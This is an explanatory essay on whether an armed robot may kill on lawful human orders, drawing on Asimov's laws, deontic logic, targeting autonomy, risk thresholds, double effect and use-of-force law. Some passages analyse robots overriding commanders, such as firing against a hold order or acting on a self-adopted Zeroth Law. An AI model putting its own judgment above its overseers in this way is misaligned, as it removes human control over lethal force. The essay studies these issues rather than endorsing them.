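# May a robot kill on lawful human orders? The conflict with the rule against harming humans

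## The question and the terms it uses

Police officers and soldiers may sometimes kill people lawfully, and their superiors may sometimes order them to. But a famous rule in robot ethics, the study of how robots should behave and how people should build and use them, forbids a robot to injure a human being. This rule is the First Law of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction. Armed forces already kill with robots such as drones, and Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), expects weapons that choose their own targets to be used in law enforcement as well as in war. The question is what a robot should do, or what its makers should build it to do, when someone with the authority to order a killing orders it to kill.

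Four claims together produce the conflict:

1. A robot must never kill a human being.
2. Some officials may lawfully kill, and may lawfully order others to kill.
3. A robot must carry out the lawful orders of those who have legitimate authority over it.
4. Some of those lawful orders are orders to kill.

These claims cannot all hold. Suppose a robot receives a lawful order to kill. Claim 3 requires it to kill and claim 1 forbids it, so the robot breaks one of the two whatever it does. In deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, O means "it is obligatory that", and K can stand for "the robot kills". Claim 1 gives O(not K) in every situation, while claims 3 and 4 together give O(K) in at least one. Standard systems of deontic logic do not allow both at once. Some philosophers think that real duties can conflict, and they would say that the robot does wrong either way. That view is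 little help to an engineer, who has to design the robot either to obey the order or to refuse it.

This derivation does not use claim 2 directly, but claim 4 depends on it. If no official could lawfully order a killing, a robot could obey every lawful order without killing anyone. Claims 1 and 2 are consistent on their own, because a legal permission is not a duty. An officer whom the law allows to shoot does not usually break the law by holding fire. Even if the law let police forces use armed robots, a robot that never fired would still comply with it. The conflict arises when a robot is ordered to kill, because an order can require a subordinate to do something that was previously only permitted.

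Whether it does so depends on what kind of authority the superior has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a liberty to rule from a power to impose duties. A government with only the liberty does no wrong in issuing and enforcing commands, but people don't necessarily have a duty to comply. If a government with the power to impose duties sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to obey it, and on most accounts they have that duty because of who set the limit, not because 55 is the right number. Claim 3 requires the power to impose duties. If a commander merely does no wrong in giving the order, the robot is still free not to shoot, and claim 1 still stands. Even a power to impose duties may be limited. A manager, for example, can decide what an employee does all day without being able to override the objection that a task is dangerous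 or immoral.

There are several ways to resolve the conflict, and each gives up or revises one of the claims. One is to allow exceptions to the rule against killing, so that claim 1 is no longer absolute. Another is to bar robots from the task. Claim 4 is then false, because an order that would be lawful if given to a human officer is unlawful when given to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a partial ban of this kind. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of a person or whose target profile represents people. The ban would not cover weapons that a human steers and fires.

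One can also give up claim 3, at least for orders to kill, and let robots refuse them. Asimov's robots work this way, since his Second Law requires them to obey orders only when doing so does not conflict with the First. Or one can hold that the rule against harming humans binds people, not machines. On that view the robot is an instrument, like a rifle, and claim 1 is wrong to apply the rule to it. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, urges readers to turn from the morals of machines to the ethics of the people who build and use them. The philosopher Tom Sorell, in Robohub's *Asimov’s laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (2017), points out an awkward gap in Asimov's laws, which address only robots and so cannot be broken by a human who directs a drone to kill. A strict pacifist would also escape the conflict, by denying that anyone may kill or order killing,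 but that position is about all killing, not robots in particular.

### Permission, excuse and authority

An act is legally permitted if the law does not forbid it, and morally permitted if doing it is not wrong. Acts are often permitted in one sense but not the other. For example, breaking a promise to a friend is usually legal but often wrong, and driving through a red light with a dying passenger may be illegal but right. Claim 2 is about the law, but most people who repeat Asimov's rule mean it as a moral rule. If we read the "must" of claim 3 as a legal duty and the "must" of claim 1 as a moral one, the logical contradiction disappears, because the robot would have a legal duty to fire and a moral duty not to. The practical conflict would remain, because the robot could not fulfill both duties.

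The distinction between a justification and an excuse comes from criminal law. Ferzan (2011), in *Justification and Excuse*, describes both as defences that come after an admission or finding that the defendant committed the offence. A justified act was permissible, as in the standard example of killing an attacker in self-defence. An excused act was wrong, but the agent does not deserve blame for it, as when a person kills while insane. The textbook chapter *Underlying Theories of "Excuse"* describes an excuse as a claim that the actor "should not be blamed or punished for causing that harm". Both defences end in acquittal. According to *Justification versus Excuse*, from the same textbook, the drafters of the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, doubted that they could draw the distinction sensibly and thought the added complexity would outweigh its benefits.

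An order to kill might justify the killing, in which case the subordinate who fires does nothing wrong. Or it might only excuse the subordinate, because the killing was wrong but they had no way of knowing that, and whoever gave the order is to blame. An excuse is a reason not to blame or punish someone afterwards, so it gives an engineer no reason to build a machine that fires. An order can therefore settle what a robot should do only if it justifies the killing.

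Legitimate authority is a recognised right to decide on the use of force, whereas power is only the ability to get one's way. A thief who steals the control codes of an armed robot has power over it but no authority. De facto authority lies between the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state has it when it keeps public order and people generally obey its commands because many of them believe, rightly or wrongly, that it has the right to rule. The distinction between authority and power matters more for machines than for soldiers, because a soldier can usually tell a stranger from his commanding officer, while a machine responds to whoever holds the controls unless its designers prevent this. Asimov's Second Law covers orders from human beings in general. Singer objects that nobody wants an armed robot that takes orders from just anyone, and asks whether he would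 want Osama bin Laden to be able to command his. Claim 3 avoids this objection by limiting obedience to orders from those with legitimate authority.

Legitimate authority does not make every order lawful. A lawful order is one that the law allows the superior to give and generally requires the subordinate to obey. A police chief who tells an officer to beat a prisoner holds a legitimate office but gives an unlawful order. Philosophers also disagree about whether legitimacy brings a moral duty to obey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, most people probably think it does. Some hold that the duty is separate or arises only under further conditions, and anyone who takes that minority view already has grounds to doubt claim 3.

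### Three ways a human can stand behind the death

A human-authorised killing is one a machine carries out after a human with authority has ordered or approved lethal force. The term covers very different events.

In the simplest case, a human steers the machine and fires its weapon from a distance. A drone pilot, for example, looks at a screen, picks out a person and releases the missile. The human can make all the decisions about the target, while the robot does little more than carry them out.

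In other cases the machine searches and proposes a target, and a human approves it. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, classes such machines as "semi-autonomous". They may track and rank targets, point them out to an operator and time the shot, but they are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, seems to work this way in the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) cites an interview in which the company's chief executive said that the drone identifies a potential target and the operator then decides whether to attack.

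Finally, a human may activate an autonomous weapon, a machine that then selects and attacks targets itself. The human still decides on a kind of target, a place and a period of time. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar emitters in the early 1990s. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons are already used against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervising. The supervisor may be able to stop an attack, but the Department of Defense still counts a supervised weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input from the operator.

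Writers on the subject often refer instead to a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, takes "in the loop" to mean direct involvement in a process, "on the loop" to mean oversight of a process that otherwise runs by itself, and "out of the loop" to mean no human presence in it. Approval of each target corresponds roughly to "in the loop", and activation under supervision to "on the loop". The phrases are ambiguous unless the writer specifies which loop is meant. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies an aircraft as hostile and releases the missile, which flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is therefore in the loop for the launch decision but out of it for the guidance.

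The boundary between approving a target and activating a machine is hard to draw when the target is a group. An operator can select "that column of tanks" without choosing each tank. The Department of Defense counts this as selection by a human if the group is a particular one, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not if it is a general class, such as all tanks of a given model. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons draws much the same line. In September 2026 its chair explained, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel behind the attack have determined themselves. If they name only a category and the system decides which members of it to attack, the weapon is still autonomous. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), made the related point that a weapon does not stop being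 autonomous because a human sets the parameters of its targets.

In one hard case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is doubtful whether the humans still selected the targets.

Many machines can do more than their users let them, which also makes "autonomous" hard to define. The expert group's chair explained that its working definition depends on what a system can do, whereas Just Security treats the choice to let a weapon act alone as part of what makes it autonomous. An Altius whose operator approves each strike could therefore be autonomous under the first definition but not the second. For the question whether a robot may kill on human orders, it is more useful to ask what the human did on the particular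 occasion. By that test, the same drone may be a remotely fired weapon one day and an autonomous one the next. States have not settled the separate dispute over how much a human must do before the killing is acceptable.

### Three test cases

In the Hostage case, a man with a rifle is holding six people in an office and has already shot one of them. Negotiation has failed, he has said he will kill another, and he is now raising the rifle. No officer has a clear line of fire, but an armed police robot in the corridor does. Only a lethal shot will stop him in time. The officer in command, who has the legal power to authorise such a shot, orders the robot to take it. The case is designed to meet policing standards, which allow force only as a last resort. The First Law gives no clear answer because it forbids a robot both to harm people and to let them come to harm through inaction. Sorell similarly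 points out that a drone both follows and breaks the First Law when its controller directs it to kill attackers to save fellow citizens.

In the Camp case, thirty enemy soldiers are asleep in a camp some way behind the front. They are in uniform and in good health, they have not surrendered, and there are no civilians nearby. They threaten nobody tonight, but they will be back in the fighting within days. The commander has no troops close enough to capture them and orders a robot to kill them while they sleep. The order is lawful because the law of armed conflict generally treats enemy soldiers as lawful targets even when they are asleep. Unlike in the gunman case, there is no victim whom the robot would rescue by firing. Someone who would let the robot fire on the gunman because six lives are at stake therefore needs a different reason to let it fire here.

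The Surrender case is set in the same war. Four enemy soldiers come out of a dugout with their hands up, put down their weapons and walk towards a robot that carries a machine gun. The commander, watching through the robot's camera, has nobody to guard prisoners and orders it to shoot. The law of armed conflict forbids this. The order is manifestly unlawful, which means that any ordinary person would see that it is illegal, and a soldier who obeyed it could not plead the order as a defence. Claim 3 covers only lawful orders, so nothing here obliges the robot to fire. The rule against killing also forbids the shooting, but a robot that simply obeyed its commander would still kill the men.

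Each case can have any of the three forms of human involvement, and the form matters greatly in the Surrender case. If the commander fires by remote control, he sees the raised hands and shoots anyway. If he activated an autonomous weapon an hour earlier with an order to attack enemy soldiers in the area, the order may have been lawful when he gave it, and there may be no human who sees the surrender. That danger is one reason the ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Surrenders to robots have already been reported. *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) describes a video in which three Russian soldiers, one of them bleeding, leave a shelter with raised hands and lie down in front of a Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun. The robot's manufacturer published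 the video, nobody has independently verified it, and it does not show whether any Ukrainian soldier was nearby. In October 2026, Kyiv claimed that an operation with robots dropped behind enemy lines had led to the capture of more than 250 Russian troops, according to *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026).

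## What a rule against harming humans forbids

Isaac Asimov worked out the Three Laws of Robotics with the magazine editor John W. Campbell in 1940, and first published them in full in the 1942 story "Runaround". People who think a robot must never kill usually have the First Law in mind. That law forbids a robot to injure a human being and also forbids it to, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm", and both requirements take priority over obeying human orders.

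Asimov wrote the laws to generate plots, and he later said they were just ambiguous enough to create the conflicts he needed. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) nevertheless treated the stories as thought experiments about real machines, because Clarke believed the laws had influenced working engineers. He asked whether any set of rules like these could reliably control a robot.

### Injury, inaction and obedience

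The ban on injury protects all humans, whatever they have done. In Asimov's story "Evidence", collected in *I, Robot* (1950), Alfred Lanning, a scientist at a robot company, insists that a robot may not judge whether someone deserves to die and may not harm anyone, "variety skunk, or variety angel". The rule therefore still protects the gunman in the Hostage case after he shoots a hostage, and it protects the thirty sleeping soldiers, although they are lawful targets in war. Even shooting the gunman in the leg would break the rule, because a leg wound is an injury.

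Taken literally, the ban is also too strict for ordinary life. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, pointed out that it would stop a driverless car from braking hard to avoid a collision, since this gives the passengers whiplash. The car might not even leave the driveway, because driving in traffic always risks injuring someone. A robot surgeon could not make the first cut of a life-saving operation.

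In another respect the ban is too weak, because it restrains a robot only from injuries it can foresee. Clarke cites Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, in which a human tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. The drinker dies of poisoning, and neither robot knew it was helping to commit a murder. A commander could divide the task in the Camp case the same way. One machine could map thirty warm objects on the ground, and another could receive coordinates and an order to drop its load there. Neither would have the information it needed to apply the First Law.

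The ban on harmful inaction requires a robot to protect humans on every side of a conflict. Clarke notes that under the laws no class of humans, not even a robot's owner, deserves more protection than another. If the commander in the Camp case sent human troops instead, a robot that learned of the raid would have to wake the enemy. In the Surrender case, the robot would have to hold its fire and also shield the four men from any soldier who came to shoot them. Clarke similarly concludes that a robot may have to restrain a victim who is fighting off an attacker, because the First Law gives it no means of telling a good person from a bad one.

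In the Hostage case the two requirements contradict each other whatever the officer orders, and they would do so even if no officer were in the building. Clarke observes that the First Law as written does not provide for a case in which a single terrorist threatens many lives.

Asimov saw the difficulty. In "Evidence", the robot psychologist Susan Calvin asks what a robot would do if killing a madman were the only way to stop him from setting fire to a house with people in it. She says that the robot would do its best not to kill him, but that if he died it might go mad, "having broken Rule One to adhere to Rule One in a higher sense". In other stories, robots that face two equally strong demands freeze. A frozen robot doesn't fire, so the result for the hostages is the same as if it had decided to let them die.

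Because obedience ranks below both requirements, no order can authorise a killing. Clarke says that the First Law prevents people from using a robot as a tool or accomplice in murder. It also prevents a police commander with full legal powers from using one to kill. But the ranking also weakens human control, because a robot that may kill under the First Law may do so without human authorisation. If a robot resolves the contradiction in the Hostage case in favour of the hostages, it must fire even if the officer has told it to wait, because an order cannot excuse harmful inaction.

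### Three readings of the First Law

We can remove the contradiction in at least three ways, by reading the law as an absolute constraint on what the robot itself does, as a duty to minimise harm, or as a constraint that gives way when enough lives are at stake. Asimov's stories contain support for each reading.

On Lanning's absolute reading, the ban on injury always takes priority. The robot must still rescue people, but only by means that injure nobody, so it may not shoot the gunman. This reading relies on a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. Philosophers often test that difference with trolley problems, which derive from Philippa Foot's work. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another case, a surgeon could kill one person and use the organs to save five. Many people would divert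 the trolley but would not take the organs, although the numbers are the same. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, note that small changes to such cases greatly alter people's judgements and that people do not generally agree on many of the answers.

Under the absolute reading, nobody can trick a robot into killing by feeding it false figures about how many lives a shot would save, because the figures don't affect what it does. This argument for the reading applies especially to machines. The obvious argument against the reading is that the hostages may die while an armed robot stands in the corridor without shooting.

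What the absolute reading forbids also depends on which acts count as the robot's own. "Evidence" is about a district attorney whom a rival accuses of being a robot, and Lanning wonders how a robot could do a job that sends people to their deaths. Calvin replies that the prosecutor has killed nobody. He presents the facts, a jury decides on guilt, a judge passes sentence and an executioner kills. By this reasoning, a police robot could track the gunman through a wall and report his position to a human marksman. But a drone that releases a missile after an operator has approved the target is in the executioner's position, even though a human made the decision.

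Without the requirement to rescue people, the rule would only ban injuring them, and Asimov showed that this leaves a loophole. In "Little Lost Robot", officials have robots built without the inaction requirement because ordinary robots kept "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Most people would call this killing, even though the robot expected no injury when it released the weight and afterwards only failed to act. The same question arises when an armed drone can still break off its attack after launch, so a constraint on killing has to cover everything from release to impact.

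On the minimising reading, the two requirements express a single aim, that as little harm as possible should come to human beings. Clarke quotes a 1974 story which explains that robots cannot practicably judge people's talent or usefulness to society, "So we go by numbers." Goodall gives a simple formula for a machine of this kind, which he devised for cars that cannot avoid a crash:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

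Here X is an action, x is one of its possible outcomes, s(x) is the severity of that outcome, and P(x | X) is its probability if the machine takes that action. The machine calculates the sum for each action and picks the action with the lowest sum. Goodall considers the severity function the most morally difficult part, because it has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale. The Hostage case is easier if we count only deaths and give each a severity of 1.

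Suppose four of the six hostages are within the gunman's reach, and each has an 80% chance of dying if the robot holds fire. The expected number of deaths is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. If the robot fires, it has a 90% chance of killing the gunman, which counts as 0.9 expected deaths. There is a 10% chance that the shot fails and leaves the hostages in the same danger, which adds 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.32. Stray bullets add 0.05 among bystanders. The total is 0.9 + 0.32 + 0.05 = 1.27, well below 3.2, so on the minimising reading the robot must shoot.

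The result depends on how many hostages are in danger:

| Hostages in danger | Expected deaths if the robot holds fire | Expected deaths if it fires | Hostages saved per death the robot causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 1.27 | 3.03 |
| 6 | 4.80 | 1.43 | 4.55 |

With one hostage in danger, the minimising robot lets the gunman shoot. This is hard to accept, because killing an attacker to save an innocent person is a standard example of a justified act. The robot holds fire because it counts the gunman's life as equal to the hostage's. If it didn't count his death, it would expect 0.13 deaths from firing and 0.8 from holding fire, so it would fire. But to discount his life, the robot would have to judge that he had done something to lose his protection, and Lanning says a robot may not make such judgements.

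The Camp case is much harder to calculate, because killing thirty sleeping soldiers saves lives overall only if it prevents more than thirty other deaths, and the robot would have to forecast the war to know that. Sorell's Robohub article suggests that armies with drones may greatly reduce the total loss of life. Part of his argument is that robots can replace soldiers who would otherwise die, but that is no reason for the robots to kill anyone. In the Surrender case a minimising robot would normally spare the four men, but their protection depends on its forecast. The commander has nobody to guard them, and if the robot expected them to pick up their weapons again, it might calculate that shooting them would save lives.

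On the threshold reading, a robot may kill to prevent a much worse result, but not to achieve a slightly better one. A character in Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* comes close to this when he says that "harm through an active deed outweighs, in general, harm through passivity". The last column of the table shows the effect of giving active harm a definite extra weight. With four hostages in danger, firing saves 3.2 − 0.32 = 2.88 of them on average and causes 0.95 deaths, counting the gunman and the bystanders, so it saves about three lives for each one taken. A threshold of three to one narrowly permits the robot to fire, but a threshold of five to one forbids it even with all six hostages in danger.

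Critics of threshold views object that any particular number is arbitrary. The result may also depend on differences that nobody in the corridor could measure. If each of the four hostages has a 75% chance of dying instead of 80%, the ratio falls to 2.84, and a robot with a threshold of three has to hold fire. A defender can reply that many sensible limits, such as the voting age, are arbitrary at the edges, and that a high threshold at least prevents killing in doubtful cases. An engineer would still have to choose the number, and so decide in advance how many people the robot will allow to die rather than shoot.

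The choice of reading matters most in the Hostage case. The absolute reading forbids the robot from attacking the sleeping soldiers, and the other two allow it only if the robot has remarkable evidence about the lives it would save. So anyone who wants robots to fight in an ordinary war needs a different rule.

### When the robot is not sure that it will kill

The absolute reading is also hard to apply, because a robot can rarely be certain whether an act will kill. A ban on every act with any chance of killing would stop the robot from doing almost anything, while a ban only on acts certain to kill would almost never apply. The second ban would permit the shot at the gunman, because that shot might miss. The natural solution is to forbid acts whose chance of killing someone exceeds some limit, say 5%.

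Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that such limits cause problems. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) describe Smith and Jackson's main example in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If he isn't, shooting him might mean intentionally killing an innocent man, which many moral theories forbid absolutely. A limit would allow the shot if the chance that he is innocent were small enough.

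The 5% limit causes trouble when there are two such acts. Suppose a police robot fires one baton round, a blunt projectile meant to stun, at each of two rioters. Each round has an independent 4% chance of killing the person it hits. Each shot is below the 5% limit, so the rule allows it. But the chance that at least one rioter dies is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784, or 7.84%. The rule forbids an act with that much risk, so the robot may fire at either rioter but not at both. After seventeen such shots, it is slightly more likely than not that someone has died.

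Aboodi and his co-authors reply that moral constraints protect individuals and, according to a summary of their paper, rest on the status of each person rather than that of the group. Each rioter can object to a 4% risk of death, but neither faces a risk of 7.84%, so the two permissions don't conflict. If the robot fired twice at the same rioter, his own risk would be 7.84% and the rule would rightly forbid it. This seems a good answer to the logical problem, but it does not stop a fleet of robots from imposing a 4% risk on each of a thousand people, which would kill forty of them on average. The designers would need a separate limit on total deaths.

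Another reply is to treat very small chances of harm as zero. Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* that absolutist theories can then give enough guidance about risky acts. That would let Goodall's car leave the driveway. But small chances add up over many robots and many years, so a manufacturer can't ignore them even if each robot could on its own.

The limit could instead apply to a whole mission, so that the robot could fire at one rioter but not at both. The designer would then have to decide where a mission begins and ends, and a robot that had taken a 4% risk in the morning might be unable to take another in the afternoon.

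Lazar (2017) suggests a way to avoid a sharp limit. He argues that harming someone is objectively worse when the act was more likely to harm an innocent person. On this view, the objection to an act grows steadily with the risk, and other reasons may outweigh it. But a robot built on this principle would no longer have the absolute rule that the limit was meant to preserve.

These questions matter in the Camp case if we change the rule to protect only the innocent. Suppose, contrary to the original description, that each of the thirty figures has an independent 4% chance of being a civilian. The robot could attack any one of them within the 5% limit, but if it attacks all thirty, there is about a 71% chance that it kills at least one civilian. The robot's errors may not be independent, however, because the same software classifies every figure. In the extreme case, there is a 4% chance that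 all thirty are civilians and a 96% chance that none are. The expected number of civilian deaths is 1.2 either way.

### Does the robot intend to kill the gunman?

Some moral theories forbid only intended killing, and allow deaths that an agent foresees but does not intend. The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, sets the conditions. Dennis and Fisher turned it into rules for a computer program. The program gives each consequence a positive or negative value and lists what causes what. An act is permissible if it is not bad in itself, at least one intended consequence is good and none is bad, no bad consequence is a means to a good one, and the total value is positive.

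To test whether a death is the means to a rescue, the program deletes the death from its model, leaves the other causes in place and checks whether the rescue still happens. Dennis and Fisher found out how strict this test is when they wrote rules for a smart home that was supposed to turn on the lights during a fire at night so that people could see to get out. They had given the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. Because the lights had a negative value and were a means to the evacuation, the program ruled the evacuation out.

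We can run the same test on the gunman. The bullet wounds him so that he can no longer fire at the hostages, and it also kills him. If we delete his death from the model but leave the wound, he is unconscious and the hostages are just as safe. His death is therefore a side effect, and the program may permit the shot. But if we delete the wound, he goes on to shoot the hostages. The wound is the means of saving them, so the program has to forbid the shot if the wound has a negative value. Under the First Law it must, because the law forbids injury as well as killing. Double effect therefore does not resolve the contradiction in the First Law.

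Dennis and Fisher are moving towards a smart-home solution that treats electricity use as a later result of the lights being on, not as a feature of the lights themselves. A programmer could make the shot at the gunman permissible in the same way, by assigning a negative value only to his death. Whether the robot may kill him would then depend on which event the programmer gave a negative value.

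Philosophers raise a related objection to double effect. If someone aims at a man's head and claims that he only wanted to stop the man, the death seems too closely tied to the aim to count as a side effect. Otherwise the commander in the Camp case could claim that he never intended the thirty soldiers' deaths, since it would suit him equally well if they slept until the war was over, and double effect would forbid very little.

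Double effect handles the 0.05 expected deaths among bystanders better. Nobody intends those deaths, and they are not a means of saving the hostages, so the principle allows the risk if the benefit is large enough. But the robot is then allowed to endanger bystanders but not to injure the attacker, which is backwards. Many versions avoid this by protecting only innocent people from intended harm. Thomas Aquinas, to whom the doctrine is usually traced, also made an exception for people who kill with public authority.

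### Changing whom the rule protects

Asimov put an exception above the First Law. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots infer a Zeroth Law, which forbids them to harm humanity or, through inaction, let it come to harm. A robot may then kill one person if humanity as a whole would otherwise suffer. This resembles a threshold view with a very high threshold, but nobody can count humanity's interests the way they can count hostages. A human roboticist in the novel objects that humanity is an abstraction and asks whether the robot can point to it. The exception would not apply in the Hostage case, where only a few people are in danger. In the Camp case, it would apply only if the robot believed the war was being fought for humanity's sake, which both sides might claim.

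The Zeroth Law also takes priority over obedience. Clarke points out that the robots adopt it on their own judgement, because they believe they can deal with the difficulties better than anyone else, and that it makes them more paternalistic towards humans. A robot following this law might refuse a lawful order to kill, or kill without one, and either way it would rely on its own forecast of what is good for humanity.

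Other stories keep the First Law but change the definition of "human". In *Robots and Empire*, the robots of the planet Solaria recognise only people with a Solarian accent as human, so they can attack anyone else without breaking any law. Clarke quotes a passage saying that the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". An army could likewise use uniforms or faces to define who counts as human.

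Clarke concluded from Asimov's stories that no set of rules can reliably constrain a robot's behaviour. Fiction cannot prove this, especially when its author was looking for ways to make the rules fail, but engineers have met some of the same difficulties. Dennis and Fisher's smart home followed its rules correctly and would have left people in a burning house, because its designers had not seen what the rules implied. In other work, they used model checking, a method that searches through a system's possible behaviours, on a robot that ranked its options by Asimov's laws. They showed that the robot broke a lower-ranking law only when every other option broke a higher one, but they could not use this method to show that the ranking was morally right.

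The National Interest's *The Third Offset Must Update Asimov's Laws of Robotics* proposes a narrower definition for real armed forces. The Third Offset was an American programme, announced in 2014, to regain a military lead through technologies such as robotics. The article calls a ban on harming any human "a nonstarter for military doctrine" and predicts that the armed forces will replace "human" with "friend" in the First Law. The law would then forbid a robot to injure a friend or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. To tell friends from enemies, the robot would use a more complicated version of the systems armies already use to avoid shooting at their own side. The article acknowledges that an enemy could hack such machines and turn them against their owners.

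The friend rule removes the obstacle in the Camp case, because the sleeping soldiers are not friends. But it does not make human authorisation necessary. If obedience ranks below it, as in Asimov's laws, a robot that sees an enemy about to shoot a friend must act even when its commander has ordered it to hold fire. The rule also protects far too few people, because enemy civilians and wounded enemy soldiers are not friends in the military sense. It would not protect the four men in the Surrender case either, so a robot that obeyed the order to shoot them would have followed its rules. Later codes of robot ethics rewrite the First Law in other ways, some of them with the law in mind.

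## When the law permits killing in policing and in war

Asimov's laws bind only robots, whereas real law gives duties, permissions and punishments to persons, meaning human beings and organisations such as companies or states. The law does not count a robot as a person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, mainly to settle who pays for the damage they cause, but the Commission never proposed one. A robot therefore cannot commit murder or hold a legal permission to kill. Saying that a robot may lawfully kill a gunman means that a human may lawfully use the robot to kill him.

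If that translation is right, an order to a robot is legally closer to pulling a trigger than to instructing a subordinate. When a police commander orders a human marksman to fire, both must judge whether the shot is lawful, and both may be held responsible for it. Only the commander makes that judgment if the order goes straight to a machine. If someone else operates the robot, there is still a second person who can refuse.

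The existing law on killing applies well to robots when a human picks the target. In the Hostage case, the officer sees the gunman through the robot's camera, believes he is about to shoot, and decides to kill him. The legal analysis would be much the same if the officer held a rifle.

Suppose instead that the officer sets the robot to shoot anyone in the office who raises a rifle, then turns to other work. A hostage wrestles the rifle from the gunman and lifts it out of his reach, and the robot kills her. No one, including the officer, ever believed she was dangerous. The killing was unlawful because no human was entitled to use the robot to kill her.

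In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California upheld the assault conviction of a man who had rigged a pistol to fire at whoever opened his garage door. The pistol had hit an unarmed sixteen-year-old in the face. The man argued that the law would have let him shoot a burglar if he had been there. The court replied that someone who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas "deadly mechanical devices are without mercy or discretion". Although the case concerned a private citizen, and a police robot has far better sensors than a rigged pistol, the court's objection still applies unless the robot can judge, at the moment of firing, what the law requires an officer to judge.

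In war the translation stays valid for longer, because enemy soldiers remain lawful targets from one hour to the next. It fails in the version of the Surrender case where the commander activated an autonomous weapon an hour earlier, because his decision does not cover men who have since surrendered. The state is still responsible under international law for what its forces do with their weapons. Convicting the commander of a war crime is harder, because prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, and he may have had neither.

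### The policing standard

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty that most states have joined, bars the state from "arbitrarily" depriving anyone of life. States may not suspend this article even in a public emergency. The word "arbitrarily" leaves room for some killing by officials, but the treaty does not define it.

A United Nations crime congress adopted a more definite standard in Havana in 1990, the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials. The principles are not a treaty, but courts and human rights bodies often rely on them. Asaro (2016) reprints many of them in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* and asks whether a robot police officer could comply.

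Under Principle 9, police may use firearms against people only in self-defence or the defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few related situations, such as arresting someone who presents that kind of danger. Less extreme means must also be insufficient. If police intend to kill, the shot must meet a stricter test and be "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The order in the Hostage case must meet that stricter test because the officer is ordering a lethal shot.

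Asaro condenses the international rules into four conditions. Force must be necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury, and it must be discriminate, proportionate and accountable to the public. Some of the other principles would affect how police could use a robot. Officers must identify themselves and give a warning before they fire, unless that would be dangerous or pointless, and they must get medical help to the wounded as early as possible. A robot could give the warning through a loudspeaker, but police would need people close behind it to treat serious injuries such as a chest wound.

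Under European human rights law, courts also examine the decisions that lead up to a shooting. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the deaths of three members of the Irish Republican Army, whom British soldiers shot in Gibraltar in 1988. The soldiers believed that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control, but none of them had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. The court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reason, that they had to shoot, and it found that their actions did not violate the right to life. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated that right in the way it controlled the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

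A court can ask whether a soldier's mistaken belief was honest and reasonable, but it has no established way to apply that test to a robot whose classifier chooses its targets. It could examine only the planners, who would have to show that they had allowed for the robot's mistakes before they sent it in.

Under the Fourth Amendment, a police shooting is a "seizure" and must be reasonable. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned a Memphis officer who shot a fifteen-year-old burglary suspect in the back of the head as the boy climbed a fence, although the officer was fairly sure he was unarmed. The Supreme Court held that police may not use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious physical injury to them or others.

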